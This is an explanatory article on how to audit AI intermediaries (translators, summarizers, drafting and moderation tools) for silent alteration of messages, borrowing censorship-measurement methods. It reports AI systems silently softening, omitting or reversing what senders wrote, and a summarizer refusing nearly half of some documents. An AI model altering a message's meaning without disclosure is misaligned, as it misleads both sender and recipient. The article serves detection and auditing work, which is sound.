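# Detecting silent alteration of user messages by AI intermediaries

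## What silent alteration is and why neither side notices it

An AI intermediary is an AI system that processes a message between the person who writes it and the person who reads it. Phones condense incoming texts into a line or two, social networks translate posts, email programs offer to write the reply, and chat platforms screen what their users send each other. In each case, the original is what the sender wrote and the delivered text is what the recipient reads. Silent alteration is a change of meaning, force or position between the two that nobody tells the affected people about.

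Researchers study such systems under the name AI-mediated communication. In the field's founding definition, *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) described it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of a communicator. The paper classified the systems along several dimensions, two of which matter a good deal for detection. Magnitude is how much the system changes, from a corrected spelling to a whole new message. Autonomy is how far it can act without the sender's supervision. "AI intermediary" is slightly broader than the paper's definition because it includes moderation systems, which usually work for the platform and not for either correspondent.

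### One message, four jobs

AI intermediaries do four main jobs: translation, summarization, drafting and moderation. Suppose a tenant writes this to the owner of her building:

> The heating in flat 12 has been off since Monday. I have reported it twice and Mr Doyle has done nothing. My daughter has asthma. If it isn't fixed by Friday I am filing a complaint with the council.

The table gives an invented result for each job. In the translation example, she wrote the same words in Portuguese, and the owner reads only English.

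| Job | What the owner reads |
| --- | --- |
| Translation | The heating in flat 12 has been off since Monday. I have reported it twice and am still waiting for Mr Doyle. My daughter has asthma. If it isn't fixed by Friday I may contact the council. |
| Summarization | Heating off in flat 12 since Monday; tenant would like it fixed by Friday. |
| Drafting | The heating in flat 12 has been off since Monday and I have reported it twice. I know Mr Doyle is doing his best. My daughter has asthma, so if it isn't fixed by Friday I will file a complaint with the council. |
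| Moderation | The heating in flat 12 has been off since Monday. I have reported it twice. My daughter has asthma. Could you send me some advice on keeping the flat warm? |

All four read like something a tenant might write, or like a fair note of what a tenant wrote. The summary shows omission, which means that claims in the original are missing from the delivered text. It leaves out the asthma, the two earlier reports, Mr Doyle and the threat of a complaint. The translation shows softening, a loss of force, certainty, anger or offensiveness while the subject stays the same. It still mentions Mr Doyle and the council, but "has done nothing" has become waiting, and a definite complaint has become a possible phone call.

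The draft contains a stance shift, a change in the position a text takes on a question. The tenant blamed Mr Doyle, but the draft excuses him. In the moderated version, the system made a substitution, replacing the sender's claim or request with its own. This is also a redirection, because the new request leads the owner away from the complaint to a harmless related subject. Substitution includes plain insertion, where the recipient reads words that the sender never wrote in any form.

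Blocking a message is easier to notice than altering it. If the building's app had refused to deliver the message, the tenant might have seen an error, or waited for an answer and then asked the owner whether the message had arrived, and the owner would have said no. After an alteration, the owner truthfully says yes, so the only check people ordinarily make doesn't reveal the problem.

### Who can see what

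The sender usually has only the original message and the recipient has only the delivered text, so neither can compare the two to see whether anything changed.

Some products let the recipient see the original message. A reader can often switch a translated post back to the source language, but that is little help to someone who needed the translation. On an iPhone, tapping a summary opens the full notifications, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac, but the reader has to choose to do so, and summaries are meant to make that unnecessary. When moderation rewrites a message in transit, the recipient may have no way to see the original.

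Recipients also tend to assume that the named sender wrote the message. Hancock and colleagues observed that people often don't disclose AI involvement. They cited earlier research in which readers blamed the sender for spelling errors even when the spellchecker had failed, and thought the same might be true of AI. An owner who reads the softened letter would then conclude that the tenant is not very upset.

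Drafting is the exception, because the sender sees the new text before sending it and could compare it with what she meant. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested how much protection this gives. They asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs on political propositions. A chat model (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then produced another paragraph from the writer's input, which was just an agreement score, a list of reasons or the full paragraph. The writers were told to edit the AI text until it reflected their opinion.

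The writers edited the AI version 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Other people then rated both versions without knowing which came from an AI. They judged the writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme in the AI versions, on a 100-point scale, and perceived 3.7 points less anger. The effects were smaller but persisted when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

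Carelessness is only part of the explanation. In about half of the cases where writers preferred the AI text, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph. Yet the same writers mostly disliked the idea of an AI making their politics look more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them about this before they edited. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they changed the text or which version they chose. Evidently, a sender can see both texts and still approve a change she would reject if someone described it to her.

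### Cases that came to light

The known cases mostly surfaced because somebody happened to hold both versions.

In October 2023 a TikTok user called ytkingkhan heard from a friend that Instagram was mistranslating certain profiles. He put the word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic phrase for "praise be to God" in his own profile and pressed "See translation". 404 Media reported that the result was "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". He then tried the Arabic phrase alone and got "Thank God". Because he had removed the word and the flag together, he could not tell which of them mattered. After he posted his video, the translation changed to a shorter version that still contained "terrorists", so the first result would have been hard to prove without his recording.

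Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised and said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations". Six days later the company had still not explained the cause, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. In December Senator Warren's office raised the mistranslation again in a letter to Meta's chief executive, among wider complaints about the suppression of Palestinian content. A profile's owner could easily miss a mistranslation like this, because people seldom press the translation button on text they wrote themselves.

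Apple's Apple Intelligence software summarises a stack of notifications from one app in a single line. In December 2024 it did this to three BBC news alerts, and part of the resulting line read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. The line appeared to come from the BBC's own app. The BBC knew what it had published and complained that month. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. After further criticism, Apple switched the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps and kept them, in italics, for other apps.

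Apple has since brought the news summaries back in iOS 26. News apps now carry the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" under each summary, but other kinds of app do not, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. Users choose whether to turn the feature on, and iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* quotes the setup screen's warning of mistakes that "could misrepresent the meaning of the original notification". The January suspension never covered personal and professional messages, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* points out. A tenant whose message is summarized on the owner's lock screen cannot see the summary and has no press office to dispute it.

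A third case involved a politician with staff who could read both languages. In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his respects to an actress who had died. Meta's English translation said that Siddaramaiah himself had "passed away". *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death* quotes his office's complaint that many users "may not realise" they are reading an automated translation. Meta again apologised, saying it had "fixed" an issue that "briefly" caused the error. The next day the translation was still wrong, saying that the dead actress had paid the respects.

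Newsrooms keep finding more examples because anyone can check an altered headline against the published one. Google's Discover feed put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on an article that reported the opposite, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026). Google says these lines are titles for trending topics, not headlines. The technology site 9to5Google found a false AI headline on one of its own articles and noted that readers had to press a "See more" button to see the notice about AI.

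All of these alterations were glaring, and most made news. A complaint that arrived slightly milder than its author intended would rarely make news, so the public cases are a poor guide to how common subtler alterations are.

### Error, side effect or rule

An alteration can have three origins, and an audit must keep them apart because each calls for a different remedy.

An ordinary error serves no purpose and follows no consistent direction. The Kannada translation looks like one, since nothing about the garbled sentence suggests that anyone wanted it. The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025) attributes the mistake to a machine translation error in Meta's model, which is more or less the company's own account.

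A side effect of training is a consistent bias that a model picks up from its data or its developers' tuning, without anyone writing it as a rule. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, suspected this in the Instagram case. A model trained on many English texts linking Palestinians with terrorism may reproduce the link when the word "Palestinian" appears beside Arabic script. Nicholas and Bhatia told 404 Media that they could not be certain, because Meta disclosed too little about its systems. Others guessed that a disgruntled employee or state pressure was responsible. The two translations alone are not enough to show which explanation is right.

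Better evidence for side effects comes from tests in which models are told to preserve meaning. Price (2026), in *AI writing tools don’t always preserve meaning*, describes a study by the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in which four openly available models rewrote social media posts on 13 contested issues. The researchers told every model to improve the writing without changing the intended meaning, but three of the four moved the posts consistently in one direction across multiple topics.

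A deliberate rule is an instruction or filter that somebody put in place. The game platform Roblox rephrases players' chat, and some translation services drop text on politically forbidden subjects. Such rules can be well meant. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat system in which two people never read each other's words. Each talks to an AI agent standing in for the other, and the agents pass on selected information. To help political opponents talk calmly, the paper proposes that the agents leave out emotional outbursts and relay only the core arguments. It calls such changes "modulation" rather than errors.

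A rule can also have effects that its author did not intend. The same Oxford study recreated a feature on X in which the Grok model explains users' posts. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, Grok was more supportive of pro-life posts than of pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the imbalance to one line telling it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. That line does not mention abortion, so finding the rule behind an alteration does not prove that someone intended the result.

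### From a difference to an audit

Honest rewriting also changes the text. A translation replaces the words, a summary leaves things out, and a sender may have asked for a politer draft. A difference between the original and delivered text therefore doesn't prove silent alteration by itself. The test is whether the meaning, force or position changed more than the task required, and often whether it changed more for some people or subjects than for others.

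The second test can expose a pattern in summaries that each look acceptable alone. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit group AI Forensics, examined the model behind Apple's summaries using 200 invented news stories. Each story had four versions, identical except for the main character's ethnicity, and the model summarized every version ten times. The summaries mentioned ethnicity in 53% of cases when the character was White, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. It is normal for a summary to keep or drop such a detail, so only the comparison shows that the model treats the groups differently. Because AI Forensics wrote the stories itself and ran them through Apple's developer tools, the percentages measure the model's behavior on test texts, not how often the problem occurs in people's real messages.

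An audit is a planned version of what the TikTok user did on a hunch. The auditor first chooses two messages to compare, such as the tenant's original letter and a version that blames an outside plumber instead of Mr Doyle. She sends both through the system and keeps a copy of each as sent and as delivered. Then she measures which claims the system added or removed, how much it weakened each letter, and whether it changed the letter's position. She repeats the test many times, and again some weeks later, because these systems can give different answers to the same input and companies update them without notice. If the system keeps treating the two letters differently, she changes one part of it at a time, where she has access, to find out whether the model, its instructions or a separate filter is the cause.

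## How censorship researchers detect deletions that no one announces

An auditor of AI intermediaries can borrow methods from internet censorship researchers, who test websites, search engines, email providers and translation services, usually without the companies' help, to find out what a service removes and which words trigger the removal. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes the usual way of sorting censorship systems by where the filter sits, which can be on the user's device, on a company's server, or in the network between the two. AI intermediaries mostly run on devices or company servers. For example, Apple's summaries run on the phone, while a social network translates posts on its own servers.

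Where the filter sits affects how much the user notices. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), a study of Chinese search censorship by a research group at the University of Toronto, points out that China's national firewall produces a connection error when it blocks a site. A search engine that leaves the same site out of its results shows no error, so the user may never learn that the site exists.

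### Test lists and control measurements

A test begins with a list of things the censor might remove. Nobody can try everything, since the web had more than 359 million registered domain names in 2023 and the number of possible sentences is unlimited. For *Missing Links*, Citizen Lab tested people's names, content it already knew to be sensitive, and text from news articles, which it kept adding as the news changed. It ran these tests on eight platforms, including the search engines Baidu and Bing and the social network Weibo, and found more than 60,000 censorship rules.

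Testing a long list of names can reveal a banned person the researchers didn't suspect, and testing news articles can reveal a rule that a company added last week. But researchers can't find rules about subjects they don't test, so the 60,000 is a minimum. Lists also go out of date. Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) found in *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?* that the censors had replaced over 85% of the firewall's forbidden keywords since 2014. Someone who reused a 2014 list would mostly have tested keywords that were no longer banned, and might have concluded that censorship had eased.

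A missing result also means little without a control, which is the same test run from a place where the researcher expects no censorship. Suppose a news site won't load on a phone in one country. A censor may have blocked it, or the site's server may have crashed. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) collects tests from volunteers who run its OONI Probe app on their own connections, and compares them with control measurements. If the site doesn't load from the control location either, it is probably down for everyone, but if it does, the problem is probably closer to the volunteer.

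*Measuring Internet Censorship* (2026), which summarizes OONI's approach, warns that false positives are common in this comparison. The same site may load on one network and fail on another, and some censors slow a site down without cutting it off. OONI's software therefore labels each result "blocked", "down" or "OK" and attaches an estimate of how reliable the label is.

Search engines posed a further problem for Citizen Lab because some censorship rules return no results, while others return an ordinary-looking page on which every result comes from an approved website. To detect the second kind, a researcher has to check which websites the results come from as well as whether there are any results.

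Using another country as a control doesn't help when a company filters its answers there too. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) found that Microsoft's search engine Bing failed to suggest certain people's names as users typed, in the United States and Canada as well as in China. Any single name might be missing for an innocent reason, such as few people searching for it, so the researchers looked at many names together. They showed statistically that chance could not explain the missing Chinese political names in the United States. Some process must have affected names that are sensitive in China more than other names, but a statistical result like this can't identify who set it up or why.

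Some other gaps in Bing's suggestions look accidental, such as the omission of Dick Cheney and other people named Dick. The search engine DuckDuckGo had the same political gaps as Bing because it uses Bing's suggestion data. AI intermediaries can also share components, so two apps that run on the same model are poor controls for each other.

### Accounts at both ends of a channel

Private messages need a different test because a researcher can't look into other people's inboxes. She opens two accounts, sends a suspect message from one to the other, and then sends a harmless message by the same route. If the harmless message always arrives and the suspect one never does, a bad connection isn't the reason. She also has both the original and the delivered text, unlike the tenant or the building's owner in the earlier example.

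Citizen Lab used this method on the Chinese chat app WeChat for its 2016 report *One App, Two Systems*. WeChat filtered messages by keyword for accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, but not for accounts registered abroad, so one type of account could serve as the control for the other. The app had once notified users when it blocked a message, but by the time of the report it dropped messages without telling anyone. It also blocked more keywords in group chats than in chats between two people, so finding no censorship in one part of an app doesn't rule it out in the others.

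Sometimes a tester can tell from a mail server's reply whether a message was censored. Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China*, studied the country's most popular email provider. According to a *Paper summary* on an internet censorship forum, QQMail's servers returned "550 Mail content denied" when another mail server delivered a message with forbidden content. If the content was acceptable, they returned "250 OK" when the recipient existed and "500 Mailbox unavailable or access denied" when the recipient didn't. The tester could therefore learn the filter's verdict without using a second account or sending anything to a real person.

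When an AI intermediary rewrites a message, nothing prompts it to send a code like this, because the mail server registers a successful delivery.

### Halving a blocked message

Once a tester has a message that a filter blocks, she usually wants to know which words are responsible. If the filter reacts to a single word, she can find it by sending half of the message. If the filter blocks that half, the word is in it; otherwise, it is in the other half. She then splits the half that contains the word and repeats the test until one word remains. An eight-word message takes three queries, because each one rules out half of the remaining words.

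Many rules react only to a combination of words. Halving the message fails when the cut separates those words, because both halves get through. *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, presented at a 2019 workshop on open communications, addresses this problem. One simple solution is to remove words from the end of the message until the filter stops blocking it. The last word removed must be part of the combination. The tester keeps that word and searches the words before it for the rest of the combination.

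Suppose the app in the tenant's building blocks any message that contains both "Doyle" and "council". The tester, who doesn't know this rule, starts with an eight-word message that the app failed to deliver.

| Query | Text sent | Result | What the tester learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Doyle ignored me, so the council will hear | Blocked | The block is repeatable |
| 2 | Doyle ignored me, so | Delivered | The first four words are not enough |
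| 3 | Doyle ignored me, so the council | Blocked | The first six words are enough |
| 4 | Doyle ignored me, so the | Delivered | "Council" is part of the trigger |
| 5 | council | Delivered | "Council" needs a partner |
| 6 | Doyle ignored council | Blocked | The partner is in the first two words |
| 7 | Doyle council | Blocked | These two words are enough |

Seven queries are enough. "Doyle" got through without "council" in query 4, and "council" got through alone in query 5, so the rule requires both words.

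Deleting one word at a time would have taken nine queries, counting the first, so the saving on a short message is small, but it grows quickly with length. Each search for a word takes about log₂ *n* queries, where *n* is the number of words and log₂ *n* is the number of halvings needed to reduce *n* to 1. For a thousand words, that is about 10. Finding a two-word rule in a message that long takes at most 22 queries: one to confirm the block, 10 to find the first word, one to test that word alone and 10 to find its partner. Deleting the words one by one would take 1,001 queries.

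The method assumes that the filter treats the same message the same way every time, and that adding words to a blocked message never gets it through. The second assumption is false for QQMail. Knockel and Ruan found that some of its forbidden combinations had "extenuating" combinations, which switched off the censorship when they appeared in the same email. Many of these were as politically sensitive as the forbidden ones, and the researchers could not explain why they existed. A tester may therefore see a long message arrive, cut it in half and find that the filter blocks one half. Her results would then seem contradictory unless she also looked for words that permit a message.

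Human reviewers complicate this further, because Chinese platforms also employ people to check what their automatic filters flag. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* reports that a worker at a major search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that first-round reviewers inspect more than 10,000 flagged items a day. At that speed a reviewer could easily give different verdicts on the same text, and halving would then return whatever words were left when the verdict changed.

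### Translations with sentences missing

Among older censorship studies, those on machine translation are the most relevant to AI intermediaries, because a translator produces new text and can leave something out. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms on its translation app* describes an early case, in which users spoke or typed sensitive phrases in English. The app translated "Taiwan independence" into Mandarin as "Taiwan", and a spoken "Tiananmen massacre" as the single character for "big". When the user typed the Mandarin for "Taiwanese independence", the app returned an asterisk.

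An asterisk at least suggests that something is missing. "Taiwan" looks like a complete translation even though the political claim is gone, so someone who couldn't read Mandarin would have no reason to doubt it. As a rough control, the newspaper tried similar phrases in Baidu's translation app and found no such restrictions.

In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) tested five translation services available in China, from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft (Bing Translate). All five automatically removed text on forbidden subjects. When a user's text triggered a rule, the service typically left out the offending line or sentence, or the entire translation. Only Alibaba gave any notice. The Citizen Lab researchers concluded that people in China who need a translation service to read uncensored news or use an uncensored chat app may still face censorship.

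A summary on the research site Lantern gives further details, but a language model wrote it, and it carries a warning to review it before relying on it. It puts the total at 11,634 rules, while the paper's abstract gives "over 10,000". According to the summary, Alibaba's notice read "Query csi check not pass", so even the one service that admitted to a problem didn't tell users what it was.

Alibaba and Bing checked only the text users typed, not the translation. Baidu and Tencent checked both with the same rules, and Youdao used separate rules for each. Most of the rules were in Chinese, so an English sentence about a banned subject could pass the first check at any of the services, but Baidu, Tencent or Youdao could still remove its Chinese translation. As a result, people translating into Chinese met noticeably less censorship with Alibaba or Bing.

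An audit that tested translation only from English to Chinese would make Alibaba and Bing look more open than they are. Testing the same phrases from Chinese to English could give very different results.

The services also applied some rules less reliably than others. Tencent enforced between 4% and 5% of its rules inconsistently, so the same text might lose a sentence on one attempt and keep it on the next. According to the summary, this happened because servers sharing the traffic held different versions of the rules, or because the rules changed quickly during testing. A tester who sent each phrase only once would have missed some of these rules. Repeating each test takes little effort, and it matters much more with systems designed to vary.

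Youdao's rules were the strangest. The researchers found 9,414 of them with their general test set, more than for any other service. One consisted of the character for "snail" repeated six times, followed by three other Chinese characters and the letter D. A person would be unlikely to write such a rule, but combinations like it consistently triggered censorship. Youdao most likely runs a classifier alongside its keyword list. A classifier is a model that has learned from examples which texts to reject, and it may react to features that mean nothing to a reader.

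If that is right, the total of 11,634 needs careful interpretation. A tester who keeps shortening a blocked text will always reach some smallest set of words that the service rejects, whether a person typed that set into a list or a classifier learned to reject it. Counting each set as a rule makes sense for a keyword list, but for a classifier the sets are just points where the tester ran into one learned boundary, and more testing would keep finding more of them. Since Youdao accounts for most of the total, the total is a poor measure of how many subjects anybody chose to ban. The finding that all five services delete text does not depend on it.

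The rules overwhelmingly targeted political subjects. Of 286 rules randomly selected across the services, most concerned dissidents, Communist Party leaders, the Tiananmen Square crackdown, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong or criticism of the government, and only one concerned erotic content. The researchers interpret the near absence of pornography as a sign that the censors either didn't expect an audit or no longer care to hide the system's purpose. That is possible, but a company might simply worry less about people translating pornography than about people translating political news.

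### How much a user would notice

It is harder to say which service censored the most. Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West, reported in June 2024 that Citizen Lab had found Bing's translations more heavily censored than those of Baidu and Tencent. Bing withheld the entire translation if the text mentioned President Xi Jinping, while the Chinese services tended to delete only the sentences concerned. But according to Lantern's summary, Tencent also withheld the entire translation when the text contained any of 15 versions of Xi's name, including nicknames, Latin-alphabet spellings and characters in reverse order. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Xi's name is a poor example of how the companies differ.

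A user who gets back five paragraphs with two sentences missing will probably not notice the deletion. A service that returns nothing censors more severely by the ordinary measure, but an empty box is as easy to notice as a blocked message.

When a service deletes only a sentence, a tester can see from the gap where to look and has to search only a dozen words for the trigger. If the service returned nothing, she would have to search five paragraphs. She can also surround a suspect sentence with plain ones about the weather and check that those are translated, to confirm that the translator was working.

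Nobody appears to have published a retest of the five services since 2024. Baidu's practice changed a lot between the newspaper's check and the later study, and the firewall's keywords have also changed over time, so the counts may no longer be accurate for any of the five. The results are still good evidence that commercial translators have silently dropped sentences.

### Pages that changed on the way

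All of these tests check for missing content. *Detecting In-Flight Page Changes with Web Tripwires*, a 2008 paper by Reis, Gribble and colleagues at the University of Washington and the International Computer Science Institute, describes a test that can also detect additions and substitutions. A publisher puts a small program inside a web page. When the page opens in a visitor's browser, the program compares what arrived with what the server sent. It can report a difference to the publisher and warn the visitor.

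The team put the tripwire on its own page and attracted about 50,000 visitors. Around 500 of them (1%) received a page that had been altered in transit. The University of Washington's *In-Flight Web Page Modifications* attributes 70% of the changes to software on the visitors' own side, and others to internet providers and firewalls. Some providers had inserted advertisements, and some of the inserted code was malicious. Other changes were meant to help, such as scripts that blocked pop-up windows. Several kinds of change, including well-meant ones, introduced bugs and security holes into pages that had been safe.

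The tripwire has a great advantage over the two-account test because it measured what happened to real visitors. A tester who writes her own messages can establish that a service alters certain text, but she can't tell how often people send text like that. Reis and colleagues could measure how often alteration occurred among visitors to their page, though those visitors may not have been typical.

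The method worked because the only correct version of a web page was the exact string of characters the server sent, so a program could detect any alteration without understanding the words. A translation or summary of a letter, even an accurate one, never matches the original character for character. The tenant also can't put a program inside her letter to report back from the other end.

Encryption doesn't solve the problem either. It now protects much of the traffic between servers and browsers, which stops internet providers from inserting advertisements into pages. But the app that sends or displays a message usually runs the AI intermediary, and the app has to read the text to translate it. If the intermediary softens a complaint, an encrypted connection protects the softened version on its way to the owner just as it would have protected the original.

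### From missing text to changed text

Much of this practice carries over to AI intermediaries with little change. An auditor still needs to keep an up-to-date list of subjects that might attract special treatment, and she still gains a great deal by controlling both ends of the channel. It is still worth sending harmless messages alongside suspect ones, and comparing different kinds of account as the WeChat study did.

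The control measurement is harder to replace. OONI can check whether a website loads somewhere else because the website is the same in both places. The tenant's Portuguese letter has no single correct English version to compare against. A second translation service would have its own style and make its own mistakes, so a difference between the two versions would not show which one had changed her meaning. A human translator would help, but even good translators disagree about how angry a sentence is. Researchers can sometimes align a complete original with a complete translation, as *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* does automatically for foreign books with passages missing from their Chinese editions. This works best for missing passages and helps much less when "has done nothing" reaches the owner as "still waiting for Mr Doyle".

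Yes-or-no results are also no longer enough. A keyword filter either delivers the word "council" or doesn't, but a translator can turn "I am filing a complaint" into "I will file a complaint", "I may have to complain" or "I would like to raise a concern", each only slightly weaker than the last. The auditor has to decide how much weakening is too much, and an honest translator will sometimes choose a milder word for good reasons.

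Results are also less repeatable when a model writes the text. Halving works on keyword filters because they are fairly consistent. A model's text may differ from one run to the next, and a filter applied to that text may then give a different result. A 2026 study of Chinese chatbots, as summarized in the Circumvention Corpus, offers limited evidence of this. Four of the chatbots blocked exactly the same user inputs in all five rounds of testing, but of 349 queries whose answers triggered a block, only 29 did so in every round.

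Halving is very sensitive to this. If each of the 22 answers in the thousand-word search above had an independent one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, all 22 would be right only about 32% of the time (0.95²²). One wrong answer near the start sends the tester into the wrong half, which makes every later query useless. If she sends each query three times and goes with the majority, her chance of getting all 22 results right rises to about 85%, but she now needs 66 queries. With a graded result such as anger, she may need many repeats to tell whether a single version of the message counts as softened.

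Halving the letter also changes the context of what remains, and more repeats don't fix that. A keyword filter treats "council" the same way wherever it appears, apart from occasional exceptions for extenuating phrases, but a language model chooses its words based on the whole letter. If the auditor cuts the sentence about the asthma to see whether it caused the softening, she also makes the letter less urgent, and a translator might reasonably give it a calmer tone. To learn how the name "Doyle" affects the translation, she would do better to replace only the name and leave the rest of the letter unchanged.

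Even in simpler systems, researchers were partly lucky to have the signs they relied on. *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (2011) found that search engines revealed a lot about their censorship, but warned that they could easily hide many of the features that made the measurements possible. QQMail didn't have to tell other mail servers that it had rejected the content, and Alibaba didn't have to show an error. A system that rewrites messages hides the same information even if it wasn't designed to.

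## Choosing the comparison and building the test messages

An audit starts from a suspicion, such as the tenant's feeling that her building's app protects Mr Doyle. To test it, the auditor has to restate it as a comparison, in this case that the app changes complaints about Mr Doyle more than otherwise similar complaints about other people. The claim can also be about direction, for instance that the app makes complaints about staff milder and complaints about tenants harsher. A test can show that specific claims like these are wrong, but almost no result could disprove "the app censors people".

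### What to calculate

The auditor first gives each test message a number for how much it changed between the original and the delivered text. The number might be the share of claims that went missing, or the points of anger lost on a 100-point scale. She then averages it over the target messages, which she suspects the system treats specially, and over the control messages, which she expects it to treat normally:

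*D* = average change on target messages − average change on control messages

The table shows the average points of anger lost in three invented translation apps.

| App | Complaints about Mr Doyle | Complaints about others | *D* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 10 |

A test of absolute fidelity would measure only how much of each message survived. It would rank app A last, although A treats everyone alike, and app C first, although C removes six times as much anger from complaints about Mr Doyle. It would also require a limit on how much anger an honest translator may lose, which nobody knows. *D* needs no such limit because the control messages show what the app normally does.

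An app with a *D* of zero may still be altering messages. App A may be softening every complaint in the building, so the auditor should publish both averages along with the difference. She should also average the changes both with and without their plus and minus signs. If an app makes half of the target messages 20 points milder and the other half 20 points angrier, the average change is zero with signs and 20 without them.

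*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calculates a version of *D* for AI summaries. The team built 940 pairs of documents, each about 264 words long and presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in their claims, one of which agreed with what models have learned while the other contradicted it. The team had 22 model versions summarize the documents, then used a judge model (a language model that compares two texts) to decide whether each summary reported the claim faithfully.

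Every model summarized the contradicting documents less faithfully than the agreeing ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was close to zero on disputed questions of politics, history and science, where models have no firm answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarizing about 99% of the agreeing documents but only 66.7% of the contradicting ones. An auditor who tested it only on agreeing documents would have found it almost perfectly faithful.

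The models also failed in different ways. On safety-related topics, Claude Sonnet refused to summarize 46.6% of the contradicting documents and reversed the claim without warning in 1.3%, while one version of the open model Tulu-3 reversed it without warning in 46.9%. A reader can see a refusal but not a reversal, so the auditor should decide before the test whether refusals count as changes.

### Building a matched pair

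A matched pair consists of two test messages that are alike except for the one feature under test, so a translator has no other difference to react to. A control letter that blames an outside plumber instead of Mr Doyle would not make a matched pair, because the plumber has a different job, no name and perhaps no contract with the owner. A translator could react to any of these differences.

For example, someone might suspect that a translation app softens criticism of the Chinese government. The target message could be:

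> The Chinese government closed the clinic in my mother's village last spring. She now travels forty kilometres to see a doctor, and she has missed two appointments. Officials promised her a bus and never sent one. They lied to her, and they should apologise.

The control message replaces "Chinese" with "Indian", which leaves the length, grammar and anger the same. The story is believable in both countries because both are very large, are often in the news and have many remote villages. If the app keeps delivering "they lied to her" in the control and "they were mistaken" in the target, the country is the only thing in the text that can explain the difference.

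Small changes to the control message would spoil the pair:

| Control message begins | Other reason for a difference |
| --- | --- |
| "The government of the Republic of India closed" | Length: a summarizer with a word limit has to cut more |
| "The Bhutanese government closed" | Fame: the model has seen far less text about Bhutan and may translate less confidently |
| "The India government closed" | Grammar: the app may repair the mistake, and the repair counts as a change |
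| "The crooks in Delhi closed" | Offensiveness: a filter for insults may soften it whichever country it names |
| "The Singaporean government closed" | Plausibility: a city-state has no remote villages |

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a method for checking whether a summary includes a particular fact, sets similar conditions for swapping one fact for another. The replacement must change the claim instead of rephrasing it, match the original in type and grammatical form, and leave the sentence grammatical and plausible. One swap changes "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds".

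The two messages must also be equally likely to be true. Zahraei and colleagues varied little besides this likelihood, and faithfulness fell by as much as 32 points. If the auditor wrote about a famous scandal that happened in China but not in India, the app might alter the Indian version because it was false. A private story about one village is safer, because the model has no information about whether it happened.

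Fame is harder to match, since no other country resembles China in every way that could matter. The auditor also can't tell from a single pair which country gets the special treatment. The app might be softening complaints about China or sharpening complaints about India. She can deal with both problems by writing several complaints, such as a closed clinic, an unpaid pension and a cancelled train, and using each with six or seven governments. If the app treats only China differently, her suspicion is much better supported.

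Comparing two apps is a useful extra check. When AI Forensics tested the model behind Apple's summaries, it ran the same ambiguous social scenarios through a Google model a third of the size. Apple's model invented an association in 15% of cases and Google's in 6%, according to The Decoder, so summarizing doesn't make such errors unavoidable. Comparing apps doesn't replace a control message, because one model may be worse than another at everything.

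### Swapped names

A person's name is easy to swap, but it can suggest sex, ethnicity and age, and sometimes belongs to somebody famous. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in AI systems that sort emergency patients, changed each patient's sex and first name and kept the symptoms, medical history and medication the same. It drew the names from lists that accounted for race and for how common surnames are in the US census. It left out of the comparison 22 cases where the swap would have been implausible, such as those involving pregnancy or prostate complaints.

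*EQUITRIAGE* also replaced one Black woman's name, Keisha, with another, Aaliyah, a change that shouldn't matter. The tenant's auditor needs the same check. She would replace "Mr Doyle" with "Mr Nolan", a name that nobody in the building has, and then replace "Mr Nolan" with "Mr Keane". If the second swap changes the delivered letter as much as the first, she has no evidence that the app treats Mr Doyle specially.

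Name swaps can show that a system treats messages differently depending on who appears in them. They work poorly for presidents and celebrities, who have no equally famous counterpart to swap in, and they can't detect a system that softens every complaint equally.

### Marker sentences

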